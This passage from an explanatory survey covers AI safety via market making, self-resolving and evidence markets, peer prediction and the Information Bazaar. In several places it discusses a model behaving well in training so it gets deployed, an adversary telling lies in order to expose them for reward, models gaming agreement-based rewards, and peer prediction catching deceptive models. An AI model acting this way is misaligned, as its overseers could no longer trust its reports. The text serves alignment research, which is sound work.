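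Hubinger's solution is to make the adversary myopic, meaning that it maximizes only its reward for the current step. At 0.5, its best single move is the jump to 0.96, so it gives all three facts for yes at once. On the next step, its best move is to give all three facts for no.

The predictor should be myopic too. The adversary reads each prediction before choosing an argument, so a prediction can influence which argument comes next. A predictor that cared about its later scores might make predictions that lead to an outcome it can easily forecast. A model that cared about what happens after training might also behave well during training so that developers deploy it, and then behave differently.

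Debate also needs some myopia, because a debater has to plan over a whole debate but should not care about later ones. Hubinger thinks this is hard to check, since an inspector has to find out how far a model's plans extend. In market making, any plan that covers more than one step is a warning sign, so the inspector only has to detect whether the model makes such plans. He considers this the method's most important advantage over debate in keeping the models from becoming deceptive, although developers would have to check two models instead of one. He suggests asking the judge, with help from the predictor, how likely each model is to be looking beyond its current step, and adding that probability to that model's penalty. The predictor would then help check itself, and would need training on such questions.

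Hubinger adds another safeguard, against lies, by borrowing cross-examination from debate. At each step, the adversary could question or inspect a saved copy of itself from the previous step. If a lie moves the prediction from 0.3 to 0.8, exposing it moves the prediction back to 0.3 and earns a reward of 0.5. Once the predictor learns that the adversary always exposes lies, it will ignore them, and lying will earn nothing. Until then, the adversary earns 0.5 for the lie and another 0.5 for exposing it, so one that planned ahead could tell lies in order to expose them and collect both rewards.

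### Adding up a long list

In the comments on the post, Rohin Shah, the creator of the Alignment Newsletter, argued that the judge has a harder job in market making than in debate, because the judge has to work out the right answer from the arguments instead of just recognising which of two arguments is better.

Shah's example is the sum of N numbers, where each argument can state the sum of only two. Debaters can use the halving method from the 2018 proposal, which takes about log N steps, or ten for a list of 1,024 numbers. Shah argued that in market making the judge has no reason to believe the adversary's claim about half the list, so the judge needs to see about N additions, or 1,023 for this list. He compared market making to NP, where the judge needs a proof short enough to check, and debate to PSPACE.

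Hubinger replied that one argument is enough, however long the list, if the adversary can quote the predictor's answers to other questions. He changed the algorithm to allow this. The judge accepts only two kinds of argument:

- The sum of a list with one number is that number.
- The sum of a longer list is z, because the predictor's most likely answers for its two halves are x and y, and x + y = z.

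Suppose the list is 3, 5, 8, 2. The predictor gives 8 for the first half and 10 for the second, but 17 for the whole list. The adversary points out that 8 + 10 is 18, and the judge can check this.

The proof that a fully trained predictor is always right works by induction on the length of the list. If the predictor gives a wrong answer for a list of one number, the adversary can correct it and earn a reward, so training continues until these answers are right. Suppose the predictor is right about every list shorter than n. A list of n numbers splits into two shorter lists, so the predictor's answers for them are right, and the only argument the judge will accept leads to the correct total. Any other prediction would give the adversary something to correct, so the predictor must also be right about lists of length n.

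Hubinger argued that the same reasoning extends to R, the class of all questions that some computer program is certain to answer eventually. R is much larger than PSPACE.

The proof describes the end of training, but the judge must rely on the predictor's answers from the beginning. Shah objected that the judge cannot verify these answers. Many will be wrong early in training, and the adversary can quote one to the judge, who will then rate the predictor as if that answer were right. Another commenter pointed out that longer chains make mistakes more likely. If each of the 1,023 additions behind a total had an independent 1% chance of being wrong, all of them would be right only about once in 29,000 attempts.

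Hubinger suggested that developers could also train the predictor directly on some of the smaller questions. Shah accepted that the method could in principle solve any computable problem if the judge trusts the predictor and training doesn't break down.

### Arguments that go in circles

Sums are a convenient example because each list splits into shorter ones, until only single numbers remain. Other arguments may never reach anything the judge can check. In Shah's example, an adversary claims that 8 − 5 = 2 and cites the predictor's answer that 2 + 5 = 8. If someone questions that answer, the adversary cites the predictor's answer that 8 − 5 = 2. Anyone can see the mistake with numbers this small, but with long equations the judge might only be able to check that each one follows from the other.

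A debater can point out a circular argument if it is short enough to appear in the debate. One commenter suggested deducting a few points from debaters each time they want to examine a claim further, so that a debater whose claims never reach one that needs no further support would keep losing points and eventually lose the debate.

Hubinger replied that in market making, a judge could in theory insist that every claim rest on simpler ones, for any question a computer can answer. Shah thought no real judge would manage this. Another commenter thought the judge would only have to find direct calculations more convincing than roundabout ones. For example, the adversary could say that the last number in a list is 12 and the predictor's sum for the rest is 143, so the total is 155. Right answers would then spread from short lists to longer ones during training. The commenter admitted that this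 is less natural for questions with no obvious simpler cases, which was Shah's main concern. For instance, it is unclear what the equivalent of a shorter list would be for the question of whether a city should build a new railway.

Shah also conceded that circles might not matter in practice, because there are usually many ways to argue for a true answer and the predictor's errors are unlikely to support the same wrong answer in all of them. He and Hubinger both wanted experiments to test this.

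### The coin-flip game

Shah also doubted that training would converge. In his example, the question is how many of N coins landed heads. The predictor and the adversary can see all the coins, but the judge can look at only one at a time. The judge estimates the total as the number of heads seen so far plus half the number of unseen coins.

Suppose 600 of 1,000 coins are heads and there is time to reveal only ten. The judge's estimate starts at 500. If the adversary reveals ten coins at random and six are heads, the final estimate is 6 + 990/2 = 501. The predictor scores best by predicting about 501, even though it has enough information to give the correct answer, 600.

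The adversary has a reason to keep choosing at random. Each new coin moves the judge's estimate up or down by half a head, and the predictor cannot know which, so the adversary earns something every time. Shah suspected that a similar problem would arise even if there were time to reveal every coin. An adversary that always revealed them all would earn nothing, because the predictor would learn to give the right total at the start. By sometimes revealing nothing, the adversary could keep the judge's final answer uncertain and continue to earn rewards.

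Hubinger answered that such an adversary would not be myopic in his sense, because a myopic adversary treats the predictor as fixed and picks the best argument for the current step. It would not choose to be unpredictable to influence what the predictor learns to expect. Shah replied that ordinary training might not produce a myopic adversary, because training favours any strategy that earns more, regardless of why. He guessed that the predictor would fail to reach the truth even with unlimited data. Debate, by contrast, is a zero-sum game, and he thought one could prove that models playing against themselves reach a stable result.

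Hubinger agreed that training would need extra constraints to produce the right kind of myopia. He suggested inspecting the models' internal workings during training, but said it was still largely unknown whether that would work.

### When the judge settles on the wrong answer

Even if training works perfectly, the predictor learns to predict what the judge will think, which may be false. Suppose the judge believes that 27 × 3 is 83. In the halving game, a dishonest debater still has to steer the dispute to that multiplication to exploit the error. In market making, a predictor asked about 27 × 3 gets its best score by giving the judge's wrong answer, unless some argument would correct the judge.

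Hubinger acknowledges that the judge may find some false arguments more convincing than any true one, even after hearing all the counterarguments. He thinks the judge's settled opinion is probably better in market making than in debate, because it takes more than two positions into account, but says he does not believe this very strongly.

A misleading argument can also succeed because there is no time to answer it. Shah imagined an adversary that tells the judge it has sampled two of 100 numbers at random and found 20 and 30, so the sum of all 100 should be about 2,500. In fact it picked two of the largest numbers, and the true sum is about 1,000. Hubinger replied that the adversary will stop using such arguments if another argument would undo their effect. Shah pointed out that this works only if the counterarguments fit in the exchange.

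According to one commenter, the adversary's first message could also persuade the judge to give an extreme answer and ignore everything that follows. The prediction of the judge's answer would then be stable and accurate, because the judge would never read an argument against it. The commenter noted that debate has the same problem.

Some questions may take far longer to settle than any in training. Another commenter asked how the predictor would handle a question as hard for us as "Is liberal democracy a good idea?" would have been for an educated person in 1690. People still disagree about that question after centuries of argument. If training always stopped after a fixed number of rounds, the predictor would learn to report the judge's opinion at that point, which might depend mostly on the judge's background and psychology.

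Hubinger intended training to continue until the prediction settled, but said he could not tell what a trained model would do with a question that takes longer to settle than any it has seen. He guessed that current training methods, scaled up, would produce a model that tried to deceive its users. He presented the judge's settled opinion as a good target for training, but did not claim to have a reliable way to make a model aim at it.

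### Experiments with untrained models

*Demonstration of AI Safety via Market Making* (Holmes, 2024) presents a small working example that uses freely downloadable language models for both roles. It does not include the training steps or measure whether the method is effective.

In *From Competition to Coordination*, Gho, Muppavarapu and colleagues (2025) measured accuracy but did not train the models either. They tested 16 models from the GPT, Qwen and Llama families on five sets of two-choice questions. TruthfulQA contains questions that invite common misconceptions, CommonsenseQA 2.0 covers everyday knowledge, and Scruples contains real-life moral dilemmas from online forums. The other two sets cover basic moral intuitions and justice.

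The same model played both roles. As the predictor, it gave an answer with its reasoning and a probability. As the adversary, it saw these and wrote one sentence meant to move the probability as far as possible. The exchange ended after ten predictions, or when the last three were within 0.2 of each other. The table shows the average change in accuracy from the first prediction to the final one, in percentage points.

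| Questions | GPT (5 models) | Qwen (7 models) | Llama (4 models) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | +2.7 | +6.1 | +5.0 |
| Scruples | +1.2 | +6.1 | +1.1 |
| CommonsenseQA 2.0 | +1.0 | +6.7 | +0.9 |
| Moral intuitions | +1.8 | +6.0 | +0.7 |
| Justice | −0.3 | +10.0 | −0.9 |

The GPT figure for justice is the average of the five models' results. Gho and colleagues give −1.0, which does not match them.

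Results for individual models varied much more, from a loss of 3.5 points to a gain of 20.1. Accuracy fell in 22 of the 80 combinations of model and question set. The two gpt-oss models each lost accuracy on four of the five sets.

Gho and colleagues suggest that medium-sized models gain the most, because small models cannot make good use of the arguments and large ones have less room to improve. Some of the Qwen results fit this explanation. The 8-billion-parameter model gained at least 11 points on every set, while the smallest model's scores changed by less than 2 points. But the largest Qwen model gained 13 points on Scruples, the largest Llama model gained 17 on TruthfulQA, and the smallest GPT-4.1 model gained more than its larger versions on every set.

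The gains may also have little to do with the adversary, because the final prediction comes after the model has considered the question several times, while the baseline is its first attempt. A fairer comparison would let the model reconsider its answer the same number of times without an adversary. The stopping rule is also loose, since predictions of 0.42, 0.48 and 0.58 count as settled even though the last one changes the answer from no to yes.

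The experiment left out most of what Hubinger proposed. It had no separate judge whose final opinion the predictor had to forecast, so the model gave its own view of the question. Since nobody trained the predictor, the results cannot show whether it would learn to give the settled answer at the start, which is the purpose of the method. The adversary was told not to make anything up, and Gho and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test how the method handles deceptive arguments. They also state that market making was up to 8% more accurate than debate, but they report no debate scores.

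## Markets that pay out when the true answer never arrives

A prediction market pays traders according to what happens, and its prices can be good forecasts. Across five US presidential elections, market prices were closer to the result than polls 74% of the time, according to *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026).

An ordinary prediction market can't pay anyone until somebody establishes the result. It therefore can't be used for many of the AI outputs that most need rating, because no later event will show whether a summary of medical research was fair or a research plan was the best available. Even questions that sound factual can have this problem. *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?* (2026), a study of betting with AI forecasts, left out a market about AI model rankings. Public leaderboards can disagree on the same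 day, so the operator's choice of leaderboard would have decided who got paid.

Market making doesn't need the true answer because it pays out based on the judge's final opinion. Other designs pay out based on a trader's report or on evidence that traders submit.

### Paying traders by the last report

The simplest substitute for an outcome is the market's own closing price. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) describes a market that pays out at this price as a bubble, because nothing outside the market gives the shares any value. A trader with enough money could push the price up and then collect at that price.

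There is little experimental evidence on how much this matters. Ahlstrom-Vij, in *Self-resolving Information Markets*, found that markets settled internally had practically the same average accuracy as ordinary ones. Traders may have taken the question at face value because it was the one thing they all had in common. Another market correctly predicted 75% of attempts to replicate scientific findings, and its organisers settled it on the final prices because the replications were taking too long. But the traders had expected the real results to determine their pay, so *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* does not count this case as evidence.

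Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, propose a more careful design:

1. Traders arrive one at a time. Each sees all the earlier reports, has some private information, and reports a probability once.
2. After each report, the market closes with a small fixed probability. If this is 1 in 50, the market averages 50 reports.
3. The last k traders receive a flat fee. The others earn more the further they moved the forecast towards the last report.

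If the previous report was p, the trader's report is q and the last report is r, the trader receives:

r log(q/p) + (1 − r) log((1 − q)/(1 − p))

This is the log score with the last report in place of the outcome, minus the score that the previous report would have earned.

Suppose the question is whether a lower speed limit prevented deaths in a city. Nobody can observe what would have happened without it. The forecast stands at 50%, and Ana raises it to 70%. If the last report is 80%, she receives:

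0.8 × log(0.7/0.5) + 0.2 × log(0.3/0.5) = 0.17

If the last report is 40%, she loses 0.17.

If Ana believes 70% and expects the last report to average 70%, reporting 70% earns her 0.08 on average. Reporting 60% would earn 0.06, and reporting 90% would lose 0.07. She has reason to expect a 70% average if later traders are honest and believe her. If she thought their evidence would raise the forecast to 80% on average, she should already believe 80%.

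However, Ana's own report can influence the last one. In an example from Srinivasan and colleagues, the forecast starts at 50%, and everyone knows that the first trader's information will lead her to believe either 49% or 99%. It leads her to 49%. The second trader, who reports last, knows almost nothing. If the first trader honestly reports 49%, she barely moves the forecast and earns almost nothing. If she reports 99%, the second trader believes her and also reports about 99%, so the first trader earns 0.64.

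The flat fee is meant to prevent this. It ensures that at least k more people have added their information before the report that determines Ana's pay. Suppose each of them has one clue that points to the right answer 70% of the time. The paper's limit on how far Ana's lie can pull the average last report away from her true belief is then:

0.476 × 0.917^k

This is about 20 percentage points after 10 more reports and falls below one point after 45. Honesty can become Ana's best strategy well before then, because she loses money on a lie if later traders correct it.

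With enough later reports, honesty is an equilibrium, meaning that no trader gains by lying if everyone else is honest. The proof assumes that traders start with the same beliefs, reason perfectly and care only about their average pay. Their clues must also be independent once the true answer is fixed, and each must carry some minimum amount of information. Independence may be hard to achieve with AI traders because models trained on similar text probably share many errors, so later reports may add little new information.

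Manipulation is still possible. If 5 of 50 traders want to push the answer their way, there is a one in ten chance that one of them reports last. An organiser with k trusted traders can put them at the end.

### When everyone gives the same answer

Without an outcome to check, traders can also coordinate on an answer that has nothing to do with the question. If a scheme paid people for matching each other's answers, they could all say "yes" to everything and collect the full reward. The self-resolving market pays only for changing the forecast in the right direction. If everyone repeats the opening forecast of 50%, nobody earns anything, which is less than they would earn on average by being honest.

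This makes coordination less attractive but does not eliminate it. If everyone else is going to report 50%, Ana loses 0.09 by reporting her honest estimate of 70%. Traders could also all swap "yes" and "no" and earn as much as they would by reporting honestly, though Srinivasan and colleagues think this is very unlikely.

A variant that scores each report against the one a fixed, even number of places later has a worse problem. Traders can alternate between 1% and 99%, so that each reverses the previous report and matches the one that determines their pay. Each then earns 4.5, and more extreme reports earn more without limit. Scoring everyone against the same last report prevents this.

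Models can also learn to give uninformative answers during training. *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026) trained a small Qwen model on 64 ten-option questions, rewarding agreement among its own answers. The model mostly settled on the same letter for different questions.

Rewarding agreement can also work. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) rewarded a model for matching the majority of its own answers. On problems outside the training set where the majority had been wrong, it became right about three times as often as resampling alone would explain. Training on the true answers still worked better. According to *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), training on majority votes can improve a model at first but then collapse as the model learns to exploit its own answers.

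Peer prediction is a subtler method that rewards an answer for what it reveals about other participants' answers. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, used a small model to estimate the probability of another participant's answer before and after reading the answer being rated:

score = log P(other answer, given this one) − log P(other answer)

If reading the answer raises the probability from 10% to 30%, the score is log 3, or 1.1. An answer that doesn't depend on the question should score zero, because it provides no information.

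The researchers first trained an 8-billion-parameter model to deceive, then trained it to prefer answers with higher peer prediction scores. This recovered most of the lost accuracy, even though the predicting model had only 135 million parameters. Using a 7-billion-parameter model as an ordinary judge worked less well. In separate tests, ordinary AI judges did worse than chance at identifying deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size, while peer prediction still worked when the size difference was more than 100-fold.

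These results depend on most participants being honest. The theorems cover a participant who lies alone, and in the training experiment only one of the four models supplying answers was instructed to deceive. If most of the models gave the same false answer, repeating it could help predict the others' answers. Qiu and colleagues offer only initial results on collusion.

### Settling on evidence

*Evidence Markets* (Hossain, Andrade and colleagues, 2026) proposes settling markets on evidence that outsiders can inspect, instead of on another trader's belief. Traders can submit a probability, evidence or both, and can also express their beliefs by buying shares.

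The paper's main example is a market where traders bet on which AI model is better at some task. Each piece of evidence is a test question with its answer, and it supports every model that answers correctly.

If an outside event will decide the question, the market waits for it. Otherwise, it closes after collecting K pieces of evidence, and a lottery chooses the winner. If model i answered a share s(i) of the questions correctly, its chance of winning is:

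e^(s(i)/τ) / Σ e^(s(j)/τ)

The sum runs over all the models, and τ controls how random the lottery is. Suppose one model gets 70 of 100 questions right and another gets 50. The better model wins 88% of the time if τ is 0.1, but only 55% if τ is 1.

The randomness limits what traders can gain by withholding evidence. A trader who holds 10 of the 100 questions can change either model's chance of winning by at most 5 percentage points if τ is 1, but the limit rises to 50 points if τ is 0.1, which is little protection. A market random enough to be hard to manipulate will often pay out on the worse model. Hossain and colleagues accept this because the organiser can ignore the lottery and compare the models on the collected questions.

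The payment rule multiplies the log score by a number β, which falls as good evidence accumulates. If a trader gives the eventual winner probability q and the previous trader gave it p, the payment is:

β(new) × log q − β(old) × log p

Traders earn the most for submitting evidence when the market is least certain. Suppose the forecast is 50:50 and a new test question lowers β from 1 to 0.9. A trader who submits the question without changing the forecast earns 0.1 × log 2, or 0.07, whichever model wins. If the forecast were 90:10, the same contribution would earn 0.03 on average.

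Hossain and colleagues prove that traders do best by reporting their true beliefs and that the organiser's losses are limited. With two possible answers and β starting at $100, the organiser can lose at most $69. If an outside event settles the market, traders also do best by submitting all their evidence. If the lottery settles it, the organiser can raise τ to make the gain from withholding evidence as small as they like. The proofs assume that the evidence is genuine and costs nothing to gather. The paper has no experiments with language models.

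The market needs a judge to keep out evidence that is false, irrelevant or duplicated. Hossain and colleagues suggest using a leading language model, because traders who own shares would have a reason to judge dishonestly. A trader who thinks the judge is wrong can stake money on a written objection. The trader gets the stake back with a small reward if the judge changes its verdict, but loses it otherwise.

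The reward goes to whoever changes the judge's mind. In theory, only traders with good grounds would object, but the debate training experiments found that models can learn to change a judge's mind with bad arguments. Hossain and colleagues acknowledge that the judge remains a central point of failure. The judge's mistakes matter less when an outside event settles the market, because they can then affect only the payments for evidence.

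### Bets on statements that no observation can settle

Some statements are true or false, but no observation can establish which. A bet that a company will go bankrupt can pay $1 on the day it does. A bet that it never will can pay $1 immediately, which the holder must return if the company goes bankrupt. But neither payout rule works for the statement "from some day onwards, this server will never crash" if the server runs forever. No record of past crashes can prove or disprove the statement, because the server may always crash again and any crash may be the last.

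Checking the record at regular intervals does not work either. Each check would find a last crash so far, so the statement would pass every time, even if the server crashed every year forever. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh, 2024) proves a more general limit. Once statements can contain four alternating layers of "there is" and "for every", no computable rule for adjusting payouts over time will eventually settle on the right value for every such statement.

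They propose a game instead. Suppose Alice buys the bet on the server from Bob for 60 cents:

1. Alice names a day after which she thinks there will be no crashes, such as 1 March.
2. Bob names a finite set of later days, such as every day for the next five years.
3. If the server does not crash on any of those days, Alice receives $1. Otherwise, she receives nothing.

The price of the bet is what people will pay to play Alice's side. If the server crashes at random about once a year, she has less than a 1% chance of winning, so 60 cents is far too much. If an upgrade on 1 March ended the crashes for good, she will win whichever days Bob picks.

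The moves follow the same "there is, for every" pattern as the 2018 debate theorem. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh prove that in an idealised market of computer programs, the price approaches $1 if one computable strategy for Alice beats every computable strategy for Bob, and $0 if one for Bob beats every one for Alice. But a statement can be true even though no program can work out the winning moves. The market still settles in that case, but the theorem does not establish at what price. In a real market, the price could also be wrong because one side's moves take more computation.

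The game still has to end in something observable. The claim that a particular suspect committed a crime may never be settled by a decisive observation, although its truth affects the chances of other things, such as more evidence turning up. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh leave bets on such claims as a more ambitious problem. Whether an essay is good seems to be the same sort of question. Pallavi Sudhir's website lists markets for "subjective" questions among the projects deferred for lack of time.

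### What replaces the truth

Suppose a model's summary relies on a study that the journal has retracted. Peer prediction compares the summary with other participants' answers. If they all cite the study, a summary that also cites it may predict their answers better than one that leaves it out. In a self-resolving market, a trader who has seen the retraction can act on it only by lowering the forecast, and profits if the last report is lower too. Later traders see the lower number but not the reason.

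In an evidence market, the trader can submit the retraction notice, but it counts only if the judge accepts it. A judge who might change their mind after reading the notice could also buy it, which requires a market that sells information.

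## The Information Bazaar: a language model that inspects information and forgets it

A retraction notice is hard to sell because of the buyer's inspection paradox. Arrow (1962) argued in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* that buyers do not know what information is worth until they have it, and by then they have it for free.

Suppose a good research report costs $9 to produce, sells for $10 and saves its buyer $16. Half the reports are good and half are worthless. A buyer who hasn't read a report can only go by the average value, $8, so won't pay $10. Arrow expected buyers to fall back on averages like this. Vendors of good reports then leave the market, as the owners of sound used cars do.

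Contracts and courts can help, but not always. In *Conditional Recall*, Schlegel and Sun (2025) imagine a US agent who offers to sell the KGB a list of American spies. The KGB will not pay until it has checked the names, but once it has them, it has no reason to pay.

### Why people cannot promise to forget

A vendor cannot rely on a buyer's offer to read a report and forget it if they decide not to buy, because people cannot forget on purpose and the vendor could not check that they had. *NDAI Agreements* (Stephenson, Miller et al., 2025) gives the example of John Harrison, the clockmaker who solved the problem of finding longitude at sea. Once he had shown officials his clock, he could not threaten to take the knowledge back, and he spent about forty years trying to collect his reward. A non-disclosure agreement forbids the buyer from using what they have learned, but the vendor still has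 to notice a breach and prove it.

A vendor could instead reveal only a title or summary, or use cryptography to prove one fact about the information while hiding the rest. Stephenson and colleagues object that the buyer may not know which facts to ask about. For example, someone who wants a forklift could buy an elephant after seeing only proof that the product can lift 10,000 pounds.

Another idea is to use a drug to make the buyer forget. A comment on *Some Experiments I'd Like Someone To Try With An Amnestic* (johnswentworth, 2024) suggests that one party to a negotiation could take a sedative that blocks new memories, hear the other's private information, and record a message telling their future self whether to accept the deal. Other commenters warned that these sedatives are dangerous, impair thinking and may not block every kind of memory.

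### How the Bazaar works

Forgetting is much easier for a language model than for a person, because reading a passage does not change the model itself. The passage is only part of the model's input, and if software deletes that input, the model starts its next task without the passage.

Rahaman, Weiss and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Can Reduce Asymmetry in Information Markets*, used this to build a simulated market called the Information Bazaar. A conference version, *Redesigning Information Markets in the Era of Language Models* (Weiss, Rahaman and colleagues, 2024), appeared later the same year. The market works as follows:

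1. A person gives a buyer agent a question and a budget, and the agent posts both on a bulletin board.
2. Vendor agents search their documents and make offers. Each offer includes a price and the full text of a passage.
3. The buyer agent reads the most relevant passages and decides which to buy, if any.
4. The vendors of those passages get paid. The software erases all the other passages from the buyer agent's memory.
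5. The buyer agent drafts an answer from what it has bought. It can then post follow-up questions and repeat the process until it has no more questions, runs out of money or reaches a fixed limit.
6. The person receives the finished answer, which uses only purchased passages.

In the earlier example, an agent that can inspect reports will buy the good ones and reject the rest. It gains $6 half the time, or $3 on average, whereas a buyer who cannot inspect them gains nothing. Vendors can sell good reports again, but not worthless ones.

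Rahaman and colleagues offer a proof that inspection helps, but it assumes that reading a passage never makes it less attractive than its title did. This excludes passages that turn out to be worse than their titles suggest, which account for much of the benefit. Inspection cannot hurt a perfectly rational buyer, who can always ignore what they read, so the proof is unnecessary for such a buyer. Language models are not perfectly rational, so experiments are needed to show whether inspection helps them.

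### The simulation

The market sold passages from 725 research papers about language models, most of them from 2023. Prices depended on how often other papers had cited the first author. A passage cost about $10 in market credits on average and $100 at most, and vendors could not change their prices.

The researchers had Llama 2 70B write questions that could be answered from particular passages, then selected the best 110. They called the passage each question was based on its gold passage. The buyer agents ran on GPT-4, GPT-3.5 or Llama 2, all now several generations old.

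One test offered the agent three passages, including the gold one, for each of 30 questions. The table shows how its purchases changed when it could read the passages instead of only the paper and section titles. The figures appear to be percentage points.

| Agent bought | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the gold passage | +17.2 | +4.8 | +18.3 |
| The gold passage and others | +1.4 | +3.8 | −13.1 |
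| Only other passages | −14.8 | −3.5 | −6.7 |
| Nothing | −6.9 | −6.7 | +3.6 |

GPT-4 improved the most at finding the right passage. Llama 2 improved mainly by buying fewer unnecessary passages, and it bought the gold passage, alone or with others, only about 5 points more often. The changes in each column should add up to zero but are off by between 1.5 and 3 points, so the smaller changes may not mean much.

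The researchers then tested the whole market, mostly with Llama 2 agents because they were cheaper to run. GPT-4 graded the answers by comparing them in pairs. Answers improved as the budget rose from $10 to $200. For the same amount spent, GPT-4 tended to prefer answers from agents that could read passages before buying them, especially when spending was high. Without inspection, answers stopped improving once agents had spent about $50.

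The buyer agent's judgement may not explain all of this improvement. When the agent could inspect passages, a separate ranking model read them first and picked three for it to consider. Agents that saw only titles did not have this help.

Two people regraded 50 of the comparisons and agreed with GPT-4 about as often as they agreed with each other, but the grading also has weaknesses. GPT-4 saw a reference answer when it graded, and the researchers suggest getting that answer by asking GPT-4 the question. It may therefore give too little credit for a purchased fact that GPT-4 did not know. GPT-4 also ranked agents running on GPT-4 above the others, and the researchers could not rule out that it preferred its own writing.

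### Mistakes the buyer agents made

When the researchers offered two rewordings of one passage at the same price, GPT-3.5 often bought both, while GPT-4 and Llama 2 consistently avoided doing so. When one version cost more, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 made more mistakes, including choosing the more expensive one.

As the price of the gold passage rose from $0 to $80 while the alternatives stayed at $10, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 increasingly bought the alternatives. Llama 2 was less likely than expected to buy the gold passage when it was very cheap, perhaps because it treated a low price as a sign of low quality.

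The order of the offers also affected the models' choices. Llama 2 favoured the last of three passages, GPT-3.5 avoided the first, and GPT-4 was slightly biased against the last. A vendor who knew about such biases could exploit them without improving the information.

The researchers reduced some of these errors with debate prompting, in which the buyer agent writes an argument between two characters, one who wants the best possible answer and one who hates wasting money, before deciding. This made GPT-3.5 much better at avoiding duplicates. Debate prompting has little in common with debate as a training method, because one model writes both sides and neither is rewarded for winning.

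Thrift can also go too far. In one published sample argument, the careful character complains that the cheapest passage does not directly answer the question, but the two then agree to buy only that passage because it is cheap and mentions other studies they could follow up.

### Making the forgetting credible

The vendors in the simulation faced no risk of theft because the researchers ran the whole market. A real vendor would have to trust whoever ran the buyer agent to delete the rejected passages. Schlegel and Sun point out that software can keep hidden copies unless something prevents it.

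They and Stephenson and colleagues suggest that the buyer's and vendor's agents negotiate inside a trusted execution environment, a sealed area of a computer chip that even the computer's owner is not supposed to be able to read. The chip can also certify which program is running inside. If the agents agree, the program releases the information and the payment. Otherwise it deletes everything.

Attackers have broken into such chips before. Stephenson and colleagues therefore propose splitting a valuable secret among several hardware providers, so that k of them would have to work together to steal it. If each theft has a probability p of detection and each provider would pay a penalty C if caught, stealing a secret worth V does not pay as long as:

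V ≤ C × k × (1 − (1 − p)^k) / (1 − p)^k

With a 50% chance of detection and a $1 million penalty, one provider can be trusted with a secret worth up to $1 million, and a group of three with a secret worth up to $21 million. The $21 million limit assumes that each provider's chance of detection is independent of the others'. A flaw that let all three steal unnoticed would make that limit far too high.

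The agents also need to recognise when they can safely reveal information. *Security awareness in LLM agents* (Bottazzi and Park, 2026) asked ten models to describe an invention to a possible buyer, and scored how much each revealed from 0 to 1. The average was 0.30 when the models were told they had no protection, 0.45 when they were told they were in a sealed environment, and 0.47 when a certificate also confirmed it. When the certificate check failed, the average fell to 0.09. A valid certificate added almost nothing on average to the claim alone, and three of the ten models revealed less after seeing one. The Bazaar avoids this problem by requiring vendors to include the full passage in every offer, but a market that let vendor agents decide what to show would still face it.

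### What the decision to buy gives away

Perfect forgetting would still leave a leak, because the decision to buy depends on what the agent read. Suppose people think there is a 1% chance that a monster lives in a certain lake, and a vendor has proof that settles the matter. A buyer agent would be 90% likely to pay for proof that the monster exists, but only 1% likely to pay for proof that it doesn't, since most people already believe that. Someone who sees the agent buy the proof can calculate the new probability of a monster:

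(0.01 × 0.9) / (0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.01) = 0.48

The probability has risen from 1% to 48% for someone who paid nothing and never saw the proof.

An agent's refusal to buy information can also reveal something about it. Suppose someone about to buy a car sends an agent to read a mechanic's report on it. The agent would pay for a report of a serious fault, because that would stop the purchase, but not for a report that the car is sound. If the agent returns without the report, the buyer can infer that the car is probably fine, and the mechanic earns nothing.

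Secure hardware cannot prevent this, because the decision has to leave the sealed environment. Stephenson and colleagues note that merely learning something is possible can be valuable. During the Second World War, for example, news that the Manhattan Project had achieved a controlled nuclear chain reaction would have helped rival programmes avoid dead ends.

How much information a purchase leaks depends on what is for sale. Seeing someone buy a yes-or-no answer can give away most of it, but seeing someone buy a design for a better battery does not reveal how to build one. The leak may also be easier to control in AI training, where the developer decides what each model sees.

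Buyers also give information to vendors. *Paying to Know* (2026), a proposal for selling product data to shopping agents, points out that the data an agent pays for reveals what its owner wants, which helps sellers set prices. In an experiment in *When Agents Shop for You* (Alavi and Nozari, 2026), a model shopped for a consumer described in words, and the seller's side needed only the model's conversation to estimate almost exactly how much the consumer would pay. The Bazaar's buyer agents post their maximum budget openly. This did no harm in the simulation because prices were fixed, but real vendors could raise their prices to match.

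### The fact the agent has not seen

An agent inspecting a passage cannot see what the passage leaves out, just as a rater cannot see what a model's answer leaves out. If a vendor offers a cheap passage about a large trial of a sleep supplement, the agent may buy it without learning that the journal that published the trial has since retracted it.

The agent based its payment on the passage's ex-post value, which is how much it thought the passage was worth after reading it, but without knowing other facts that would change that estimate. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh argue that the Bazaar therefore does not eliminate information asymmetry, and that a vendor who knows about the retraction can earn more by leaving it out.

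The Bazaar's follow-up questions might uncover the retraction, but the agent asks them only after it has paid, and mainly to fill gaps in its answer. The simulation did not test whether vendors would hide such facts, because its vendors sold passages from existing papers and could not choose what those passages left out. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh propose letting the agent return to the market to buy information about a passage before it decides whether to buy the passage itself.

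## The Recursive Inspection Protocol: buying information about information

In the Recursive Inspection Protocol, which Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh published in 2026, a buyer agent asks the market whether a passage is worth buying, and vendors can offer information about that. The agent must then decide whether to buy this information, and it can ask the market about that too, down to a fixed depth.

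### What a piece of information is worth

An offer of information consists of a question I, its answer i and a price p. For the mechanic's inspection, I is whether the car is sound, i is "yes" or "no", and p is $100. The buyer has some decision to make, and U(x) is how well option x turns out. Write a for the option the buyer would choose without the information and b for the one they would choose after learning i. The information is then worth:

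U(b) − U(a) − p

Buyers don't know how either option will turn out, so they have to estimate this. The ex-post value is their estimate after reading the information:

E[U(b) | I = i] − E[U(a) | I = i] − p

Here E[… | I = i] is the average over everything that could still be true if the answer is i. For the mechanic's inspection, the formula gives the earlier figures of $900 for a "sound" report and −$100 for a "lemon" report.

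Since b is by definition the best option given i, the ex-post value, ignoring the price, can't be negative. A buyer who relies on this value will therefore never conclude that the fact they just read misled them.

### A half-truth that sells for more

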